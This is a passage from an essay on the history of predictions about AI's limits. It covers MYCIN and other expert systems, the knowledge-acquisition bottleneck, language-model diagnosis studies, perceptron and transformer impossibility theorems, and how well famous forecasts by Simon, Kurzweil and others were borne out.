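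The rules were separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applied them, so researchers could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. Companies later sold programs of this kind without any rules, calling them "shells".

### MYCIN against the doctors

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN on ten real cases of meningitis. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the one the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions, which were in random order and in the same format so that the judges could not tell which came from a computer.

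The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study* gives rounded scores of 60 for the fellow, 45 for the junior doctor and 30 for the student.

Eight judges assessed each prescriber on ten cases, giving 80 verdicts per prescriber. MYCIN got 52 favourable verdicts and the best specialist got 50. This is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists at choosing drugs for one disease, at least when somebody else had examined the patient and written up the case. The difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better. The specialists' low scores also show how often experts disagree, so "as good as an expert" is not an exact standard.

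Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as a research system that needed more evaluation first, and the meningitis study supplied only some of that. There were also practical obstacles that had nothing to do with whether MYCIN could choose the right antibiotic. It ran on a large shared computer at Stanford and had no connection to hospital records, so a doctor might spend half an hour typing in answers. Nobody had settled who would be legally responsible if its advice harmed a patient.

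### Savings at Digital Equipment

The expert system R1, later called XCON, had an easier job. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to turn each customer's order into a complete list of parts that would work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to do this, and its first version had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM, XCON removed a long stage of review and testing and cut months from delivery times.

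A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates that XCON was saving Digital Equipment $40 million a year by 1986. Communications of the ACM gives a similar figure for XCON and a related system together, and describes it as the company's own boast, so $40 million is best treated as a rough estimate. By 1988 the company had 40 expert systems. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year.

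By 1989 Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Assuming for illustration that each cost about $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million a year, which the company could easily afford if its savings were anywhere near $40 million. Most companies had less to gain. DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 each, enough to pay for one such specialist per system.

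### Why the boom ended

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist about how they made decisions, wrote down rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had caused it and went back to the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the work on DENDRAL, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional. But collecting the rules was so slow that the problem became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, and DENDRAL took almost ten years to build.

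Senator (2026) explains in *Implications for AI Research* that the cost of finding rules also ruined the business of selling expert system shells. A shell came without rules, so a company that bought one still had to pay for the expensive part.

The finished systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. In 1984 McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before then. A doctor would know to replace the lost fluid, but MYCIN's rules covered only how to kill the bacteria.

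The rules also left out the reasons behind them. In the early 1980s William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, examined this problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One MYCIN rule prohibited giving tetracycline to young children because it discolours their growing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. A doctor who knows the reason can decide that discoloured teeth are better than death from an infection, but MYCIN could not make that comparison. An engineer who wanted to change the rule had to find out from somebody else why it was there.

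These failures of capability also raised costs. An expert system could not learn from its mistakes, so people had to update it whenever products or medical advice changed.

Other failures were commercial. Many companies had bought Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the language in which researchers wrote most AI programs. The market for these machines collapsed in the late 1980s because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become powerful enough to do the same work for much less money. The collapse therefore doesn't show that expertise cannot be automated.

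Sometimes a program did its task well but made little difference. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it would save doctors little time. Companies also often had trouble fitting expert systems into their existing software, since most of these systems had to work with large databases.

Many simple expert systems survived. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use, and database companies built rules into their products. Some people had expected roughly this. A 1984 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, said that the tasks at which expert systems would improve on human experts were "very specialized and very few".

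### Knowledge that experts cannot state

One explanation for the bottleneck was that experts do not follow rules, so interviews could not uncover any. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. A cyclist, for example, can balance a bicycle without being able to explain how.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) applied a similar idea to common sense in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Researchers had found it very hard to write down even what a child knows about liquids and solids. Their rules either required more common sense to interpret or became too complicated to plausibly describe what is in a child's head. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that there might be no theory of common sense to find. A child learns how typical cases behave by playing with water and blocks for several years, and expertise could be a skill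 of the same kind.

This was mainly an argument against one method. The brothers thought neural networks, which learn from examples, deserved another chance, though they warned that building one enough like the brain "may be just too hard". They worried most about generalisation. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people agree on which pattern is sensible partly because they have similar needs and bodies. To generalise as people do, a network might therefore need humanlike desires, emotions and a humanlike body.

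The computer scientist Douglas Lenat drew nearly the opposite conclusion from brittleness. He thought programs failed outside their specialities because they had too few rules. In the early 1980s he began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that writing this knowledge down would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Lenat was proposing something close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960.

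Cyc now has about 30 million rules, more than 60,000 times as many as the first version of XCON. A private company still develops and licenses it, but it never became the general reader that Lenat had planned. According to Communications of the ACM, this was partly because nobody could make such a large body of knowledge consistent. Cyc's failure to reach that goal after decades of work gives good reason to doubt that hand-written knowledge will ever be enough, though one project cannot prove that it won't be.

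### Diagnosis by language models

Language models are a test of both explanations because they learned medicine mainly from text, without a body or rules written for them.

In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test that unfolds in steps. The doctor or model starts with a few lines about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A second model has the full case and releases only the information requested. OpenAI's model o3, directed by software that made it act as a panel of doctors, reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20% on a sample of the cases. Without the panel software, o3 still got 79%, but its tests cost an average of about $7,850 per case, compared with about $2,400 with the software and about $2,960 for the doctors.

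The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists, they could not look anything up or consult a colleague, and the journal picks cases for being unusual. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in someone who had a cold.

In 2025, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of fewer than 80 patients at a Boston emergency department, exactly as the staff had written them. With only the information available when a patient arrived, o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis about two-thirds of the time. Two senior doctors who read the same records did so about half the time. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model. o1's lead narrowed as more information became available.

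These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that diagnosis requires a human body or human needs. They fit the brothers' criticism of rules much better, because the models succeeded without anyone extracting rules from experts. They also suggest that much of what doctors know was never tacit in Polanyi's sense. Doctors had written it down, but it was scattered over millions of pages in a form that an inference engine could not use. Lenat was right that a program needs a huge amount of knowledge, but he expected people to write out most of it before the program could learn by reading, whereas language models learned by reading from the start.

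A model's medical knowledge does not guarantee that it will help a patient. In a randomised trial published in 2026 by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 people in Britain each received a description of a medical problem and had to decide what might be wrong and where to go for help. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details, and they did not always pick out the right suggestion from the answers.

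This is partly a failure of capability, since a good doctor knows what to ask a patient who leaves things out, but it does not seem to be a lasting limit. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a model, AMIE, for medical conversations and compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios, with actors playing the patients by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Doctors seldom take a medical history by text, which probably lowered their scores, and actors are likely to be more cooperative than real patients.

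Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied routine care in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The improvement depended on Penda's efforts to get its staff to act on the warnings. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups, and OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

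The models in all these studies are out of date, and current ones are considerably more capable, but testing a newer model in the same way would leave one weakness in the evidence. In Boston and Nairobi, the models worked from notes that people had written after seeing the patient. Somebody had already noticed that a man was pale or that his abdomen was tender, and had thought it worth recording. Dreyfus had complained in 1965 that programmers did the part of a task that required insight and left the rest to the machine. The studies show that a machine can reason well from a clinician's observations, but they did not test whether it could make those observations itself.

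## When does a mathematical proof show a lasting limit?

Bar-Hillel, Pierce and Dreyfus argued from the failures of early machines and from the way people seem to do the same tasks. None of them had a mathematical proof. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what one kind of neural network cannot compute. The theorems are still true, but they don't cover the different kinds of neural network that now translate, transcribe speech and play Go.

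### One threshold unit

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which was funding his work on the perceptron, presented it to the press. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, describes the demonstration. A simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be "conscious of its existence".

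Rosenblatt's team then built the Mark I, a machine with a "retina" of 400 light sensors. These fed 512 association units, each wired to at most 40 sensors, and the association units fed eight output units. Training changed only the weights on the connections into the output units. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights did a task correctly, the training procedure would find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Minsky doubted this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem. He then began to wonder which tasks had no such weights.

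An output unit is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ must then satisfy four conditions:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on: w₂ > θ
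- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training cannot find any that do.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5.

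| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew this by 1961. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, is not quite right that the Mark I could never solve exclusive-or. An association unit that fired only when two particular sensors were both lit could serve as the hidden unit, as long as other association units passed on the signal from each sensor. Minsky and Papert therefore asked the harder question of how much of the retina a single association unit must receive input from.

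### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of sensors wired to any one association unit. Perceptrons interested them as a way of combining many small local observations. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote, since a single unit that could read the whole retina could do the whole task by itself.

Parity is the question of whether the number of lit points is odd, and exclusive-or is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. Suppose there are n points and no unit reads more than k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so if we average the output unit's total over every rearrangement of the points, the average is still on the correct side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial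 of degree at most k in m, the number of lit points. (A unit that fires when two given points are both lit, for example, contributes a multiple of m(m − 1).) As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n. On the Mark I's retina, one unit would have needed all 400 sensors, ten times the limit.

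Connectedness is the question of whether the lit points form a single piece. The order it requires is not quite as high as parity's, but it grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100 by 100 grid, some units would each have to read many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert also studied perceptrons in which each association unit takes input from only a small patch of the retina. In one example, three long parallel bars have a short link at each end, joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the same outer bar, the other outer bar is separate. The figure is in one piece only when one link goes up and the other down.

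When both links are up, the figure is in two pieces, so the output unit's total, S, is at most θ. Moving the left link down changes the total by a, and moving the right link down changes it by b. Either move alone connects the figure, so S + a > θ and S + b > θ, which means that a and b are both positive. No unit receives input from both ends, so making both moves gives S + a + b, which is also above θ. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected when it is not, the same failure as in the exclusive-or problem.

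These results hold regardless of the weights, amount of training or hardware speed, but only for networks with one layer of adjustable weights, no loops, and association units each connected to a limited part of the input. Minsky and Papert pointed out that simple computer programs could solve all these problems. To test connectedness, for example, a program can mark one lit point, then its lit neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and check whether any lit point is still unmarked.

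David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, which are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Block's reply is a good defence of the perceptron as a rough model of human vision, but it is less help to someone who wants a machine that can do the task.

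### A theorem and a guess

Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its guarantee of learning, would carry over to such networks. They considered it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they allowed that somebody might find a powerful new learning theorem.

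The guess was reasonable at the time. In 1962 Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers efficiently. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had built similar networks, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it is hard to know which weights caused the error. With threshold units, a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, but occasionally flips it.

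Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, avoids the flip by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve. A small change to any weight then causes only a small change in the error. The program uses calculus to compute this effect for every weight, working backwards from the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The method has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can get stuck with poor weights, but it works well enough to train today's language models. Minsky and Papert had treated the lack of a learning theorem as a reason for pessimism about multilayer networks, but these networks proved very useful without one.

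Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988. They left the original text alone because, they wrote in a new prologue, little of significance had changed since 1969. They also denied that they had interrupted a promising line of research, arguing that progress had already nearly stopped because the field lacked basic theory. In a new epilogue, they questioned whether the recent successes of multilayer networks on small problems would carry over to large ones. That doubt has held up no better than their 1969 guess about multilayer networks.

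### Did the book kill the field?

IISc Connect repeats the popular story, in which the critique "triggered the first AI winter". Papert told a version of it as a fairy tale in an essay reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. An artificial sister wants the research money of "Lord DARPA" for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill her natural sister. Papert also admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", but he complained that people in AI had taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad. Minsky was less apologetic in 1981, when he said several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and the book "put a stop to those".

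The dates do not fit this story very well. Olazaran found that two of the three main American groups had left the field by about 1966. Widrow's group had discovered that its training rule for a single unit was excellent at cleaning up signals. Widrow recalled that the group moved toward this work because it was going well, while its neural network research was frustrating. The group soon used the rule in antennas that tuned out jamming, and other engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

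The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network, Minos, and could not train more than one layer either. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it Lisp, then spent about a year and a half persuading ARPA to pay for a mobile robot, Shakey. Digital computers were improving rapidly, and they were better suited to programs that manipulated symbols than to networks of many units working at once.

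Rosenblatt carried on, but with little money. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run the Navy's funding, recalled that the Navy could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 then limited military funding to research with direct military relevance, and a colleague at Cornell said it wiped out most of Rosenblatt's remaining grants. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

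However, Minsky's criticism began long before the book. He had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute. Charles Rosen, who led the work there, remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". So his arguments may have driven researchers away before anybody could read the proofs. This evidence comes from interviews more than twenty years later with people on the losing side, who also described technical failures that would have discouraged researchers anyway.

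The book probably did more to keep people out of the field in the 1970s. Stephen Grossberg, who was at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years felt its "dampening effects". Grossberg and James Anderson kept working in the United States, as did Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Hinton in Europe, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. It mattered a great deal that these few stayed, because Hinton went on to help revive the field in 1986.

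In a later article, Olazaran attributes the "official interpretation" of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, which used explicit rules and symbols, and to its proponents' need to justify it. His general theory is that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy. This seems too strong here, since three groups had independently tried to train hidden layers and failed in practice. But he is right that theorems about one adjustable layer did not logically justify rejecting all neural networks, though many people drew that conclusion from them anyway.

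### Nested sentences

In 1956 Noam Chomsky published a similar proof about models of language. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Chomsky proved that no such machine can handle unlimited nesting.

In the simplest case, a machine with ten states has to check whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one. There are eleven possible counts from zero to ten opening brackets, but the machine has only ten states, so at least two counts must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are three and seven. If three closing brackets follow, the machine must give the same answer in both cases, although the brackets match only in the first. A machine with more states fails in the same way when the brackets are nested more deeply.

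Chomsky argued that English has this structure, because a sentence can contain another sentence with words on both sides, as in "The man who said that S, is arriving today", where S can be any sentence, including another of the same form. The proof about machines is beyond dispute, but it applies to English only if nesting has no limit. Church notes that real text with more than two or three levels is hard to find. A finite-state machine with enough states can handle three levels, although a grammar that allows unlimited nesting may describe the language more simply.

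Hidden Markov models and the trigram models that IBM used with them are finite-state, and both were central to speech recognition for decades. Engineers found that nearby words mattered most, and that attempts to capture rare long-distance connections usually broke more cases than they fixed. Church still thought in 2011 that students should learn Chomsky's objection, because his own generation had already solved most of the easy problems and the next one would have to deal with the rest.

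Church makes the same point about the limits that Minsky and Papert found. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied a dozen *Federalist Papers* of disputed authorship. For each word, they estimated how much more often James Madison used it than Alexander Hamilton, and multiplied these ratios over a whole essay. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum, which is compared with a threshold, just as in a single threshold unit. Such a method cannot learn exclusive-or, but it can still tell two writers apart very well.

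### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have provable limits too. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each piece of text. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. Their theorem assumes the number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

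Any problem that such a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A majority gate is a threshold unit, so TC⁰ is roughly what a few layers of perceptron-like units can do when every unit may read the whole input. Parity is in TC⁰. A network with n inputs can compute it using n hidden units, where the first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The network adds their outputs with weights +1, −1, +1 and so on, and the total is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are.

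To show that a transformer cannot do a task, we also need to know that the task lies outside TC⁰. For this step, Merrill and Sabharwal relied on assumptions that most experts believed but nobody had proved when the paper came out. One is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve if the circuits' depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If that assumption is true, no transformer of the kind they studied can follow a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps and name the final cup in one pass.

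The limit loosens if the model may write down intermediate steps. It can then write the order of the cups after each swap and read it back before the next, so each pass handles only one swap. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a slightly modified design can imitate any finite-state machine, which is enough to track the cups. If it may grow as any fixed power of the length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the computer takes is also limited by some fixed power of the input length.

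All these results concern whether suitable weights exist. Even if they do, training may not find them. The results also concern inputs of unlimited length. For any fixed number of swaps, a large enough transformer could identify the cup in one pass, so we cannot use the theorem to predict the length at which a given model will start to fail.

### A barrier that nobody had proved

The Fourier transform converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Mathematicians came to believe that no method could be fundamentally faster.

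In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) contrasts this belief with sorting, where n log n is provably the best possible. There are n! possible orders for n items, and each comparison of two items can at best halve the number that remain, so sorting takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is about n log n. Even this proof covers only methods that work by comparing items. A program that sorts six-digit numbers can instead drop them into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on, finishing in six passes however many numbers there are.

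No one had proved in general that the Fourier transform needs about n log n steps, and the belief that it does turned out to be false. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³. The same release contained a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

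At a million samples, by the formula, the new algorithm saves about three steps in every ten trillion, so it has no practical value. The theoretical gain is much larger. David Harvey helped find the previous best method for multiplication, whose n log n steps were "widely believed to be optimal". In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), he calls the improvement enormous compared with those experts had made since 1971. He adds that, unlike most of the other results in the release, this one was not expected to be true.

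Cook wondered whether the small improvement would lead to a larger one, and within seven weeks it had. On 24 November OpenAI proved almost exactly how many steps the Fourier transform needs in a linear circuit, a standard theoretical model in which each step is a gate. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that each gate takes two available values, multiplies them by any constants and adds the results. For n samples, the transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and n(log n)^(½+ε) are enough for any ε above zero. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5, so the most anyone could hope to save is a factor of four or five. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which the model doesn't include, and MRI scanners will go on using the old method.

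The new lower bound replaces a belief with a proof, but it too applies only to a particular class of algorithms, those that only add up multiples of earlier values. It does not limit an algorithm that, for example, multiplies two samples together.

Optimistic beliefs that lack a proof can also be wrong. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that a computer could multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in little more than n² steps. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved that same November that the true exponent is 9/4.

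Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the Fourier transform needs about n log n gates, provided that no constant in the circuit is larger than one. His argument uses the determinant, which measures how much a calculation stretches volumes. The Fourier transform has a determinant of size n^(n/2). With constants no larger than one, each gate can at most double the largest determinant the circuit has reached so far, so the circuit needs at least log₂(n^(n/2)) = (n/2) log₂ n gates. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to the circuits of 2026 because they use larger constants. An engineer who has to keep every constant in a linear circuit at one or below, perhaps to stop rounding errors from growing, still cannot do better than about n log n.

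## Were the pessimists wrong more often than the optimists?

Bar-Hillel, Pierce and Dreyfus are well known today largely because machines later did things they had thought out of reach. Few people remember a critic who correctly predicted in 1960 that some forgotten project would fail. Ten famous mistakes therefore don't show how often the pessimists were wrong, since they could have made twelve predictions or a thousand.

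Predictions without a deadline also skew the record toward the optimists as time passes. A single success proves wrong anyone who said machines would never do a task, and proves right anyone who said they eventually would. Repeated failure can't settle the question in the pessimists' favor. Only a mathematical proof that the task is impossible could do that.

Nobody has made a fair count for the whole history of AI, but several people have made partial ones. A fair count would need every forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, that a given group made in a given period, including the ones nobody quotes now. Each forecast would need fixed wording, a deadline and a judge other than the forecaster. The count would also need a baseline, since most breakthroughs do not happen in any given five years and someone who always answered "no" over that span would usually score well without knowing anything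 about AI.

### Early optimism in context

Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts and concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. For example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosion in science. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

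Other examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. The same article called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months with the right equipment, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said his real view had been "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981, so we do not know what he expected in 1970.

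Most early papers on AI gave no timetable at all, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write about the future. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of these sceptics. He said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple, easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run on digital machines.

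At the same event, McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk Pierce out of his doubts. Minsky was willing to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce replied. "Will I live so long?" He lived until 2002, and by then computers newer than the 704 could read print and handwriting.

The best early evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. It does not depend on who later became famous. They estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human:

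- within 20 years: 27%
- in 20 to 50 years: 32%
- in more than 50 years: 42%

No computer had reached that level by 2022, so almost three-fifths of these specialists were too optimistic. The largest single group was right, though it presumably included some people who thought no computer would ever reach that level. The survey did not measure how confident the specialists were.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. One collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The excitement about expert systems in the 1980s was mostly about selling narrow programs. It is therefore misleading to say that AI researchers promised human-level machines in every decade. But the collection is a poor sample, because 46 of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists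 in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

### Marking the famous predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) draws on 257 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The dates were widely scattered, and experts' dates varied about as much as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years.

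They then examined five famous predictions. They classified each by type (a date, a scenario, a plan or a general claim about the field) and by its basis, such as a model, a past trend, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement. They extracted a falsifiable claim from each prediction, identified its hidden assumptions, and compared it with what had happened.

Their first case was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They judged the proposal very wrong but very plausible for its time. The workshop's organisers were leading experts who had seen computers do sums that only highly skilled people could do, and had no reason to suspect that understanding English would be so much harder. The verdict seems a little harsh, because the organisers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer.

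Dreyfus did better. Armstrong and colleagues called his 1965 paper astoundingly prescient because he foresaw that the optimism would fade and gave mostly the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of language. They criticized him for taking his claims too far, because he had written that progress would need machines that were not digital. Muehlhauser also admired the paper, but he thought Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules and symbols. If so, Dreyfus was describing the limit of a method and was largely right.

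Armstrong and colleagues extracted predictions from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Searle set no limit on what machines could do, but his doubts about programs that merely manipulate labelled symbols suggested that this approach would fail, and Armstrong and colleagues counted that as correct. They judged it too early to assess another prediction, that projects using brain-like components would have an advantage. The success of language models on ordinary digital chips now counts against it.

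The group gave a percentage score only to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 1999 he published a list of predictions for 2009, which the group split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed them in random order and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. In 42% of their assessments they rated the statement true or weakly true, and in 46% false or weakly false. They could not classify the rest. In his own review, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108.

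This is close to a fair count for one optimist, because the judges worked from his whole list. A score of 42% may be impressive, since many of the predictions were specific. But it is weak evidence about optimists in general, and the five cases were chosen for their fame.

### Promised dates

Simon's predictions show how far off an optimistic forecast can be. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk Simon gave at a banquet in Pittsburgh the previous November. It contained the forecast about chess and three others, all for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the four forecasts but cuts the last one short. In that version, psychological theories would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein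 quote more of the sentence, which specifies that the statements would be about computer programs.

| Forecast | Due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | True, but decades late |
| Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | Depends on the critic |
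| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs or describe programs | 1967 | False |
| Simon: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | False |
| Hinton: neural networks do better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | True of some image-reading tasks |
| Car and technology executives: various driverless cars | Mostly by 2025 | Driverless taxis in some cities, with remote human help |

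The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately mocked Simon and Newell's four predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarized his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each one. In a later email exchange about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again, although none had clearly come true by their deadline. Simon, like Kurzweil, judged his own forecasts generously, which is a good reason to use outside judges.

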